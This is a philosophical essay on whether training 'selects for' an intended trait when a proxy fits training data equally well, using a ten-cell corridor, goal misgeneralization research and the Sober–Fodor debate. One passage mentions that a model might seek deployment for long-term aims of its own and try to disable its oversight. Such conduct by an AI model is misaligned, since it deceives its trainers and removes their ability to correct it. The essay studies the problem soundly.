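# Whether training selects for an intended trait when a proxy fits the training data equally well

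## The question and the background it needs

Machine-learning researchers often describe training as a kind of selection, because it repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that improve its score. It can then seem natural to say that training "selects for" whatever the designers wanted, such as honesty or skill at a game. When another property accompanies the wanted one in every training case, however, the system gets the same score whichever it has learned. It is then unclear whether training selected for the wanted property, the other one, or neither in particular. Philosophers of biology have argued over the same puzzle about natural selection for decades, and since 2021 machine-learning researchers have deliberately created cases of it in trained networks.

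A corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, is enough to illustrate the question. An agent (a program that chooses actions) starts in cell 5 and receives the number of its own cell and the number of the cell that holds a coin. At each step it moves one cell left or right. An episode, which is one run through the task, ends with a reward of 1 when the agent touches the coin, or with a reward of 0 if it has not done so after twenty moves. In every training episode the coin is in cell 10.

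The designers want an agent that goes to the coin. After enough training the agent walks from cell 5 to cell 10 in five moves and earns its 1 every time. An agent that goes to the coin, wherever it is, would behave this way, and so would an agent that simply goes right and whose moves do not depend on the coin at all. (The corridor is a stripped-down version of CoinRun, the video game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for an experiment of this form.)

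While an episode is running, the agent and the coin are in different cells, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible combinations of positions. The rules "go to the coin" and "go right" give the same move in the 45 combinations where the coin is to the agent's right, and opposite moves in the other 45. Because the coin is always in cell 10 during training, training can include only nine of the 90 combinations, and the two rules agree in all nine.

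### How training changes a network

Cold Takes' *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard* gives a general recipe for machine learning, in which an optimization algorithm searches a space of possible models for one that does well by some measure on a training dataset. A crude version for tic-tac-toe would start with a random strategy, change a few of its moves at random, and keep the new strategy if it beats the old one.

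Modern systems mostly use neural networks and a less wasteful search. A network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains for lay readers, passes information through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The weights are the bulk of the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training can change. Write $\theta$ for all of them together. If the designers have $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, they can define a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's outputs $f_\theta(x_i)$ get further from the desired ones:

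$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Gradient descent* then computes whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times. "Selection" is a somewhat loose word for this process, because it changes one network in small steps rather than picking the best from a population of networks.

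The corridor has no list of correct moves, only a reward, and so it calls for *reinforcement learning*. The network in this case computes a *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After an episode with total reward $R$, the simplest update rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In words: if the episode earned a reward, make each move the agent took more probable in the situation where it took it. Suppose that early in training the agent goes right, left, and then right five times, and so reaches the coin after seven moves. The update raises the probability of going right in cells 5, 7, 8 and 9. In cell 6 the agent went left once and right once, so the two pushes there work against each other, and they largely cancel if both moves were about equally likely before. The stray left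 move washes out over many episodes because rightward moves turn up more often in the episodes that reach the coin. (Practical methods refine this rule a good deal, but the refinements don't matter here.)

The reward in this rule is only a number that scales the update. The corridor agent does not receive it as an input, and "rewarding the agent" is shorthand for changing its parameters in a certain way. The update depends only on the situations that occurred, the moves the agent made in them, the reward, and the current parameters. An episode with the coin in cell 2 would have produced a different update, but no such episode took place, so that case does not affect the parameters.

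The rule also has no term for what the designers intended. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, break a training strategy into a training objective, a procedure for sampling data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and a dataset into a retrained agent. They require that the objective depend only on things the developers can observe. Designers convey their intention to the system through the cases they include and the outcomes they reward. They also choose the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, which affect the solution training reaches, but neither is a statement of what the designers want.

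The *training signal* is the loss or reward that determines how the system changes. The *training distribution* is the set of situations used in training and how often each one occurs. In the corridor, it is a single layout that occurs every time.

Large language models go through the same kind of process in stages. In *pretraining*, developers train a network on an enormous body of text, typically to predict the next piece of it, to produce a general-purpose base model. *Fine-tuning*, in the broad sense, is further training on narrower material. The RLHF Book, a textbook on this later stage, distinguishes three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and format its answers, usually from worked examples. Preference fine-tuning uses human judgments of which answers are better, often through a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgments. The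 newest method rewards the model for results that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current methods for getting models to do what people want work by shaping the training data. If that is right, the limitation in the corridor example applies to these methods too, so any trait developers hope to instil must either make a difference somewhere in the data or the reward, or come from how the network happens to generalise.

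### Intended traits, proxies and candidates

The *intended trait* is the property the designers want the trained system to have, here going to the coin. A *proxy* is a different property, here going right, that accompanies the intended trait in the training cases but can occur without it elsewhere. Two properties are *coextensive in training* when every training case has both or neither. Touching the coin and reaching cell 10 are coextensive in the corridor because the agent does both or neither in every training episode, including the early ones in which it wanders and fails.

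A *candidate* is any disposition that the system could have learned and that fits the training data as well as the intended one. A disposition is what a system would do across situations, including those that never came up in training. There are always more than two candidates. In the corridor, "go to the coin if it is in cell 10, and otherwise go left" earns a perfect score. So does "move right five times", because the agent always starts in cell 5. The reward does not rule out the first of these, though nobody would expect a network to learn it.

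"Proxy" also commonly means a reward that the designers chose badly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word this way when it describes the specified objective as only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In the corridor, the reward is well chosen, because the designers want the coin touched and reward exactly that. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case in a three-dimensional game. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained alongside an expert partner that always visited them in that order. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent earned it only for the correct order, but the agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one as well.

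Friedl and colleagues give an example closer to the systems people now rely on. Developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say are then both optimal policies. They differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch, where a second opinion would be useful. More correct verdicts on the same sort of code would fit both policies equally well.

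The same paper has a formal definition close to "coextensive in training". A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-directional definition, in which a training level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels "never offer a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal". The corridor satisfies both definitions and also a stronger condition, because rewarding the coin and rewarding cell 10 give the same reward to every policy, including bad ones. The two objectives therefore can't be told apart at any stage of learning.

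Friedl and colleagues then prove a general result about ambiguous environments. Suppose that a training strategy may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and that the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another objective that diverges badly from it elsewhere. Then the strategy may output an agent that pursues the other objective in new situations. The proof shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is. The result depends heavily on the assumption that training does not favour any of the agents that do equally well, which is probably never quite true of real learning algorithms. They have an *inductive bias*, a tendency, independent of the data, to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Two networks that both walk straight to cell 10 earn the same reward, but the next update also depends on their current parameters, which can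 differ. An inductive bias could favour the intended trait or the proxy.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that training selected for going to the coin might be about the training process, the resulting network, or how that network will behave later. Good evidence for one of these interpretations can be weak evidence for another.

What the training process selected for is a historical question about which property made the difference to the reward, and so to how the parameters changed. Philosophers of biology, following Elliott Sober, here distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the training of language models as a form of artificial selection, and holds that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, much as a toad's perceptual state is supposed to get its function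 from a history of natural selection. But in the corridor, the two rules would earn exactly the same reward, so success in training alone doesn't settle whether the weights are for going to the coin or for going right.

The question *What did the trained system learn?* concerns the network as it now is. In principle, two teams could run the corridor training from different random starting parameters, record nearly identical rewards, and end up with one network whose moves depend on the coin's position and another whose moves don't. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what will drive the behaviour of advanced systems, allows for this by treating what a system learns as depending on both how strongly training favours a pattern because of the behaviour it causes and the "implicit priors" that make some patterns likelier than others to begin with. The essay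 compares this to Bayesian updating, in which a strong prior can outweigh a modest amount of evidence.

People often draw conclusions about a trained network from its training history without noticing that they are doing so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls one version of this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a model trained on an objective will act to optimize it. The paper objects that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization always leave a model somewhat short of its objective. The corridor raises a different difficulty. The agent there gets the highest possible reward in every training episode, but this doesn't tell us what it has learned.

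What the system will do in a new situation depends on both what it learned and the situation. If the coin is in cell 8, an agent that goes right from cell 5 will touch it on the way past, so this test gives the same result for both candidates. If the coin is in cell 2, an agent that goes right ends up against the far wall with a reward of 0. Failure can also come from a lack of skill. An agent might dither in the middle of the corridor because it has never been in a situation that called for moving left, and this would be little evidence of what it is disposed to pursue. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases in which the system remains capable in the new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

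The reward during training does not by itself determine what an agent will pursue in new situations, so predicting its behaviour there has become a research problem of its own. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal objects an agent will prefer in unfamiliar situations, using its training history along with its behaviour in familiar situations or the behaviour of similar agents.

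What a language model learned can matter a great deal even when it performs perfectly in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, points out that several different motivations would lead a model to do whatever earns the most reward in training. The model might want the reward itself, or it might want to reach deployment because it has long-term aims of its own. It might also have a collection of narrower habits that happen to produce a high score. The follow-up predicts that these motivations would lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. For example, a model with long-term aims might try to disable its oversight.

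A developer who reports that "we rewarded honest answers, and the model gives honest answers in our tests" has described the reward and a sample of the model's behaviour. To determine whether the model is disposed to be honest or to say what its graders would accept as honest, we need to know whether the two dispositions would produce different answers in any of the training cases or tests. If they wouldn't, we also need to know which disposition the network tends to learn.

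## What it means to say that a trait was selected for

### Sober's distinction

Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), and illustrated the distinction with his young son's toy. Hodges' Model (2017), a blog about a framework for reflective thinking, reproduces his description of the toy from another 1984 essay. The toy is a closed cylinder with plastic discs stacked inside, and the holes in each disc are smaller than those in the disc above. When someone shakes the cylinder, balls of different sizes drop until they reach a disc whose holes are too small for them, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to be the same colour, and the smallest are black.

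After a shake, we can correctly say that the toy selected the small balls or that it selected the black balls, because they are the same balls. But the toy selected *for* smallness only, since a small pink ball would also have dropped to the bottom and a large black one would have stayed near the top.

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) restates the definition from Sober's book: there is selection *for* a trait T in a population if and only if having T causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection *of* T requires only that individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, where fitness is roughly how well an organism can be expected to survive and reproduce (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). Their fitness could be higher because T helps them or because T accompanies something else that does.

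Sober discusses a biological example from Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, two critics of the theory of natural selection. Imagine a population in which some organisms have hearts and others don't. The ones with hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the others do neither. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. Because the same organisms pumped blood and made the noise, both traits had the same average fitness advantage. Yet there was presumably selection for pumping blood and none for making the noise. Sober points out that biologists can test such claims experimentally. They could stop a heart from pumping while leaving the noise, or muffle the noise while leaving the pumping, and see how the organism fares. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can knock out each one separately and then both in the laboratory.

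A trait can spread without being selected for if it accompanies one that is. In *pleiotropy*, one gene has two effects on the organism, and selection for the useful effect can spread the other even if it is useless or harmful. In *genetic hitchhiking*, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so parents tend to pass them on together, and selection for one also spreads the other. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, discusses an example from Goode and Griffiths. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat would not have spread if it had not kept the bear warm, but a warm coat would have spread even if it had been light.

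Whether there is selection for a trait also depends on the alternatives to it and on the surroundings. Sober's definition requires that having the trait cause organisms to do better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which Sober uses against Fodor, shows the role of the surroundings. It covers populations that mate at random and in which rearing a son takes as many resources as rearing a daughter. If males are in the majority, parents who produce only daughters can expect more grandchildren, so there is selection for producing daughters. If females are in the majority, parents who produce only sons have the advantage. We therefore need to know which population is meant before we can say whether there is selection for producing daughters.

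### Why the wording of the claim matters

Every small ball in the toy is black and every black ball is small, so "the toy selected the black balls" stays true if we replace "black" with "small". But "the toy selected for smallness" becomes false if we replace "smallness" with "blackness". Philosophers call the first context *transparent*, meaning that any description of the same things keeps the sentence true, and the second *opaque*. Sober traces the opacity of "selection for" to the causal claim it contains. "There was selection for T" means that having T caused something, and two properties can belong to exactly the same things while only one of them is a cause.

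A statement that one event caused another is transparent, meaning that it stays true whichever correct description of the events we use. Suppose the shot that killed a king was also the loudest noise of the day. Then it is odd but true to say that the loudest noise of the day killed the king, and false to say that its loudness killed him. In the corridor, the agent's last move is both its arrival in cell 10 and its first contact with the coin, and it is true that this move brought about the reward whichever way we describe it. To know what training selected for, though, we have to ask which *property* of the move brought about the reward, and then the two descriptions are no longer interchangeable.

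Sober's test also requires two properties that could each, in principle, occur without the other. Artiga discusses a toy that sorts by colour and lets only red balls through. One can't ask whether it selects for being red *as opposed to* being coloured, because no ball could be red without being coloured. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask whether training selected for correct answers as opposed to answers. Being in cell 10 and touching the coin always occur together in training, but they meet the requirement because a designer could put the coin somewhere else.

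(Fodor, a philosopher of mind, came to deny that natural selection could favour one of two traits that always occur together in a population. One can still apply the definition to training and see what it implies.)

### Carrying the definition over to training

In training, higher reward or lower loss can easily replace reproductive success, but it is harder to say what should replace the organisms.

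In reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a population is the set of episodes that the agent produces. They vary, because early in training the agent touches the coin in some episodes and runs out of moves in others. The update rule makes the moves in rewarded episodes more probable, so episodes of that sort become more common, a little as successful organisms leave more offspring. The features that vary from one episode to another are *outcome properties*, such as whether the agent touched the coin. The definition then becomes:

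*There is selection for an outcome property in a training run if having that property causes an episode to earn more reward than the episodes without it.*

As in biology, selection requires differences in success. Once the agent touches the coin in every episode, there are no failures to compare with the successes, and the updates average out to zero. Selection for touching the coin happened earlier, while the agent still sometimes missed it.

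When training uses a loss on labelled examples, an outcome property is a feature of the output. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, the loss compares the model's verdict with the engineer's, so the property that directly lowers the loss is agreement with the engineer. Unlike in the corridor example, the outcome measured here is not quite the one the designers care about.

People who ask what training selected for are usually more interested in dispositions, which belong to the agent and not to the episode. Write $J(D)$ for the average reward that an agent with disposition $D$ earns in the training situations. The natural definition is a comparative one:

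*There is selection for disposition $D$ over disposition $D'$ if having $D$ instead of $D'$ causes an agent to earn more reward in training, so that $J(D) > J(D')$.*

The analogy with biology starts to strain here because there is only one agent. *Optimisation*, an online essay on distinguishing selection from planning, lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no culling and no real competition. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all the possible small steps from the current parameters, with the slope of the loss determining which step is taken. The reply seems partly right, but the other steps never happen. Sober's definition compares a trait with alternatives present in the population, whereas most of the alternatives to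 a network's disposition never appeared in any network during the training run. A claim that training selected for a disposition is therefore largely a claim about the reward other agents would have received.

*From Toys to Games*, a philosophy paper that also uses Sober's toy, argues against picturing even natural selection as a filter. That picture fits gradient descent even less well. Shaking the cylinder explains why the balls at the bottom are small, but it didn't make any ball small. Sober held a similar view about organisms. According to Helgeson's *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), Sober thought that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than different ones. Gradient descent changes a single network, so a training history can explain why that network walks to cell 10 when it used to wander. In this respect, training can explain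 more about an individual than natural selection can on Sober's view. But a training history cannot explain a trait by a difference in reward if there was no such difference.

### Touching the coin and seeking it

The program that assigns the reward in the corridor compares the agent's cell with the coin's cell and gives a 1 if they match. We can run it on positions that never came up in training, much as a biologist could muffle a heart. If the agent and the coin are both in cell 3, the reward is 1. If the agent is in cell 10 and the coin is in cell 3, the reward is 0. So touching the coin causes the reward and being in cell 10 doesn't, and there was selection for touching the coin but only selection *of* episodes that end in cell 10. (Going to cell 10 is of course how the agent gets to the coin in training, so one could call it a cause at one remove. But the reward program never checks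 for it.)

The designers, who wanted the agent to touch the coin, can infer much less from this than they might hope about what the agent is disposed to do. "Go to the coin" and "go right" both earn a reward of 1 in every training episode, so $J$ is the same for both and training does not select for either over the other.

No agent can both follow the coin everywhere and go right everywhere, because the two rules disagree whenever the coin is on the left. The two dispositions are therefore unlike pumping and thumping, where one was selected for and the other is a by-product. A single heart does both of those, just as the agent's final move both reaches cell 10 and touches the coin. The dispositions are more like two designs of heart that pump equally well. Selection would favour either design over having no heart, but it would not favour one design over the other, and which of them became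 common would depend on something else.

A very small network makes this concrete. Suppose that the agent's choice depends on just two parameters, $b$ and $w$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(b + w\,c)$$

Here $c$ is 1 when the coin is to the right of the agent and −1 when it is to the left, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $b$ is large and $w$ is zero, the agent goes right regardless of where the coin is. If $w$ is large and $b$ is zero, the agent goes to the coin.

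During training $c$ is always 1, so only the sum $b + w$ affects what the agent does. Every update changes $b$ and $w$ by the same amount, so the difference $b - w$ never changes. This difference determines the agent's behaviour when the coin is on the left, where the probability of going right is $\sigma(b - w)$. If both parameters start at zero, the trained agent walks almost straight to cell 10 in the training layout. With the coin on its left, it goes left or right with equal probability, as it did before training.

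Real networks don't have such symmetry, and it is easy to break here. If the designers had entered the coin's direction as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, $w$ would have received larger updates and each unit of $w$ would have had more effect. The same training would then have produced an agent that goes to the coin, even though coin-seeking still wouldn't have earned more reward than going right. The nearest biological parallel is a mutation that arises more often than an equally fit alternative. It may well become more common, but not because of selection for it.

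There can be selection for something that distinguishes two candidates even when their totals are equal. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses an example of Sober's in which organisms of type A are better at escaping predators and organisms of type B are better at resisting disease. The two advantages balance exactly, so the types survive equally often, yet there is selection both for escaping predators and for resisting disease. Jeler also describes a laboratory study of water boatmen (aquatic insects) by Candolin, in which larger males did better when males competed for mates, and males with a larger claw-like segment on their front legs did worse. Because large males also tended to have large segments, the study found no net selection on segment size.

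Training can hide the same kind of balance. If a reward adds a score for accuracy to a score for brevity, a model that gives long, accurate answers and a model that gives short, careless ones could receive the same total, even though training selects for both accuracy and brevity. A developer who compared only the totals would miss this. The corridor has no such hidden balance. Both candidates make the same moves in all nine training situations, so no difference in their behaviour could gain reward for one and lose it for the other.

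### What "training selected for coin-seeking" could mean

The sentence "training selected for coin-seeking" has at least these readings:

- Touching the coin is what caused episodes to earn reward. This is true.
- Agents that seek the coin earn more in training than agents that wander. This is also true. An agent that moves at random reaches the coin within twenty moves in only about 26% of episodes (if a left move in cell 1 leaves it where it is).
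- Agents that seek the coin earn more in training than agents that go right. This is false.

Concluding that the trained agent seeks the coin, and doesn't merely go right, requires the last reading, but the argument tends to seem plausible because of the other two. It starts from the fact that the agent was rewarded for touching the coin, moves to the claim that training selected for coin-seeking, and concludes that the agent will follow the coin to the other end of the corridor. "Coin-seeking" first describes what happened in the training episodes, then what the agent would do in situations it never met.

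One could reply that this separates outcomes from dispositions too sharply. Training can favour a disposition only through the outcomes it produces. Seeking the coin produces contact with the coin, which earns the reward, so selection for the outcome might also be selection for the disposition that produces it.

The premise is true, but going right also reaches the coin in every training episode. If the reply showed that training selected for coin-seeking, the same steps would show that it selected for going right. In a sense it selected for both, since each disposition earns more reward than wandering. But the reply gives us no reason to expect one over the other.

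A more careful version of the reply is that the coin-seeker would have reached the coin wherever it was, while the right-goer reached it only because of the layout. This difference is real, and it is the one the designers care about. But it could have affected the reward only in an episode with the coin to the agent's left, and there were no such episodes. Similarly, an animal doesn't leave more offspring because its heart could also pump at a temperature the animal never experiences.

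Coin-seekers would have won if the coin had moved around during training, but that is a fact about a different training run, so it doesn't help to show that this one selected for coin-seeking. Artiga makes a related objection to philosophers who argue in this way about what a frog's visual system evolved to detect. In Sober's examples, we keep the toy and the shaking fixed, change one property of the ball, and see whether it still ends up in the same place. In the frog argument, philosophers change the circumstances and then let a different visual system evolve in response. Artiga thinks it very implausible that what today's frogs detect depends on how that alternative history would have gone. Likewise, the agent in the corridor can't have earned its reward because of what would have happened in a history where the coin moved around.

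If a particular run ends with a network that seeks the coin, its coin-seeking caused it to move right and collect the reward, at least in the later episodes. But a network that simply went right would have collected the same reward. The reward therefore explains why the run produced an agent that reaches the coin in training, but not why that agent seeks the coin instead of simply going right. To explain that, we would have to look at something else, such as the network's starting parameters or how the designers encoded its inputs.

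Much the same goes for saying what a trained network is *for*. Sober calls a trait an adaptation for doing X if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused X. Suppose we apply this definition to the corridor too, and the run ends with a network that goes right. Going right spread at the expense of wandering because it caused the agent to touch the coin. By this definition, it is an adaptation *for touching the coin*, even though the agent would walk away from the coin if we put it in cell 2.

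## Whether there is a fact to find when two traits always occur together

Sober's definition assumes that when two traits always occur together, one can cause an organism's success while the other does not. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour one such trait over the other. If he was right, the same would seem to apply to training, and there would be no fact about whether the corridor run selected for touching the coin or for reaching cell 10.

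### Fodor's argument

In the snow, the polar bears that match their surroundings are exactly the white ones. If white bears came to outnumber darker ones because they caught more seals, we might ask whether there was selection for being white or for matching the surroundings. The two traits would no longer occur together on dark rock, where a white bear stands out and a brown one doesn't. Someone who thinks there was selection for matching therefore seems committed to the claim that brown bears would do better there. Philosophers call this a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen in circumstances that don't actually hold.

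Fodor, in *Against Darwinism* (2008), asks what could make such a counterfactual true. He developed the argument further with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it as follows, where T and T* are traits that exactly the same organisms have:

1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true. Roughly, T would have spread and T* would not have, if the two had been uncorrelated.
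2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is never selection for T but not for T*.

To show what a mind would contribute, Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias with the most elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices, but she is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. If zinnias with short roots had sold better, she would have chosen those. Nature has no mind, and Fodor thinks that biologists who write about what Mother Nature or selfish genes "want" are using a fiction to hide that difference.

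Laws could also determine which of two traits was selected for, because a law applies to cases that never happened as well as to those that did. Fodor doubts that there are any laws of the right kind, since whether a trait helps depends on almost everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green helps if the background is green. Blending into the background hides an animal from predators, but it may also hide it from mates. Fodor accepts that most laws outside physics hold only "other things being equal", but he argues that traits don't have even a general tendency to help, since being big is no more generally helpful than being small. He compares evolutionary success to getting rich, where each person's success has an explanation but no single theory covers people as different as Genghis Khan and Liberace.

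Fodor thinks biologists can still explain how a trait spread, much as historians cite the mud to explain Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo. But he thinks such narratives cannot support counterfactuals. For example, one could say that small mammals would have outlasted the dinosaurs even without a meteor, by stealing their eggs, or that they outlasted them only because they could tolerate the change in climate. He concludes that evolutionary explanations can survive as history, but that there is probably no such thing as selection *for* a trait.

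### Causes, experiments and laws

Sober replied in the same journal that Fodor had overlooked a simple point. "Selection for" is a causal notion, so anyone who denies that there can be selection for only one of two traits that always occur together must also deny that only one of them can cause success.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agreed that if whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which of the two is responsible by drinking the whisky neat and then drinking iced water. Sober points out that biologists do the same thing when they knock out one of two linked genes. These experiments need an experimenter with a mind, but what they reveal was true before anyone ran them.

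With the polar bears, an experimenter would have to vary the ground as well as the bear. She could put white and brown bears on both snow and dark rock and count the seals each one caught. If white bears did better on snow and brown bears did better on rock, this would be good evidence that the match mattered and that whiteness helped by producing it. (Whiteness and the match are not rivals in the way that pumping and thumping are, because being white is how a bear matches the snow.)

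Sober's example of a law is Fisher's model of the sex ratio. It implies what would happen in any population that meets its conditions, including populations that never existed, so it supports counterfactuals. Fodor's candidate laws about size leave out the environment, whereas Fisher's model includes the relevant parts of it in its conditions. Sober adds that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, and nobody infers from this that there are no laws of gravity.

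One could object that Fisher's model is mathematics and not a law of nature. Sober thinks it is a mathematical truth when stated carefully, but that the objection doesn't help Fodor. If mathematical truths can't be laws, something other than a law or a mind can support the counterfactuals, and the second premise is false. If they can be laws, the fourth premise is false.

In reply, an addendum to the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* contrasts the law of gravity, which mentions only masses and distances, with a law of evolution, which would have to mention every kind of creature and environment. This seems a reasonable doubt about a single law covering all of evolution, but Sober never claimed there was one. He thinks different models describe different sources of selection, much as physics has one law for gravitational forces and another for electrical ones. According to Ventura's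 *Against Fodor*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Godfrey-Smith partly agreed with Fodor that evolutionary biology shouldn't explain things by bringing them under general laws.

The causal reply doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that Napoleon lost the battle because of the mud, even if there are no laws about mud and battles. Sober asks why "pumping blood helped these animals and thumping didn't" couldn't be true in the same way.

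Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue, without mentioning laws, that selection is an actual causal process and what actually happens can't depend on what merely might have happened. Whether there was selection for T or for T* depends on counterfactuals, so they conclude that selection can't settle it. Sober replies that "her slipping caused her to fall" may imply that the woman wouldn't have fallen without slipping, but the statement is still about an actual slip and an actual fall. Likewise, the reward that the corridor's reward program would have given with the coin elsewhere is a fact about how the actual program works, even though no training episode put the coin elsewhere.

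### What Fodor conceded about the sorting toy

In a note to his paper, Fodor discusses a version of Sober's toy in which a filter with round holes lets through only the round marbles, all of which are red. He agrees that the device sorts for shape, not colour, and that a round green marble would have gone through if there had been one. He writes that the structure of the mechanism makes this counterfactual true. In the published wording, which Sober quotes, Fodor adds that if the toy is typical, there can be no general theory of selection, because the facts about selection will be as varied as its mechanisms.

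Sober thinks the concession defeats Fodor's argument, and this seems right. Fodor had argued that only a mind or a law could make the counterfactuals true, but in the filter's case a mechanism does. Hearts and camouflage are mechanisms too. If the holes in a filter can make it true that the filter sorts for shape, then the way a heart moves blood can make it true that pumping is what helps the animal. Fodor is left with the claim that there is no *general* theory of selection, which is much weaker than the claim that there are no facts about selection for traits.

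Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini first grant that what the toy does to the marbles is independent of their colour. They partly withdraw this a page later when, as Sober notes, they write that one might equally say it sorts for colour. They also object that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether the aim is to reach the bottom or stay at the top, but either way the toy selects for a size and not for a colour.

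The corridor's reward program corresponds to the holes in the filter. The designers could have made the reward negative, and the run would then have favoured avoiding the coin. But once the program is in place, what it checks doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. So any problem in saying what the training run selected for doesn't come from the lack of a mechanism.

### The claim restated

Several reviewers took *What Darwin Got Wrong* to deny that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made this one of their main charges in *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010). In the addendum to the 2011 paperback, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini call this view "preposterous" and deny that they ever held it. They write that there is a fact about which trait is the cause and that scientists often discover it, but they deny that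 the *theory of natural selection* can account for the difference. Natural selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and when two traits always occur together, both have the same correlation. Unlike a scientist, natural selection can't take the animal apart or run an experiment.

Godfrey-Smith had already responded to this version of the claim in *It Got Eaten* (2010), a review of the book. He imagines animals whose outer colour always goes with a certain colour of some internal part that nobody sees. A predator spots a badly camouflaged one and eats it. The animal died because of its outer colour, not its internal colour. If this can be true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then the better camouflage spreads and an internal colour spreads with it.

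Godfrey-Smith adds that we can drop the word "selection" if it suggests somebody choosing. The animals with one outer colour had more offspring because it hid them from predators, and their internal colour became common because they passed it on as well. This describes everything that happened. Asking how natural selection could then tell the two colours apart treats it as something over and above the animals' lives and deaths. He also thinks that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have the order of discovery backwards, because we learn what each trait does by studying the animals, and the counterfactuals summarise what we have learned.

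The addendum also objects to the definition itself. If "there was selection for T" means that T caused reproductive success, then saying that there was selection for T *because* T caused reproductive success explains nothing, just as calling John a bachelor doesn't explain why he is unmarried. The objection is right about that sentence, but biologists don't need it to explain why hearts became common. They can say that pumping blood helped the animals that had hearts and that their offspring inherited them. That explanation could have been false, since hearts might have spread by hitchhiking on some other trait.

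### What survives of the argument

Fodor's argument does not show that there is never a fact about which of two coextensive traits was selected for, as his own treatment of the filter demonstrates. It may well show that no single law covers every case of selection, but the causal facts don't depend on such a law.

The idea that selection can't distinguish traits that always occur together is still partly right. Suppose a second corridor team writes a program that gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10 and never checks where the coin is. If both teams start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, and the coin is always in cell 10, each episode earns the same reward in both runs. Each update is therefore the same, and the teams end up with identical networks. One run selected for touching the coin and the other for reaching cell 10. We can discover this difference by reading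 the two programs, but not by examining the networks, and it gives us no reason to expect the networks to behave differently if the coin moves.

So there is a fact about what a reward depended on, but that fact may have made no difference to the trained system. Similarly, if the heart's thumping had helped animals and its pumping had done nothing, the same animals would have had the same offspring.

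Fodor also makes a separate argument about mental states, and a version of it survives Sober's replies. He asks whether evolution, in favouring animals that protect their young, selected for an altruistic interest in offspring or a selfish interest in the animal's own genes. Suppose the two motives would lead to the same behaviour in every situation these animals ever faced. Then swapping one motive for the other would not change how many offspring an animal left, so appealing to causes doesn't help. By Sober's definition, there was no selection for either motive over the other.

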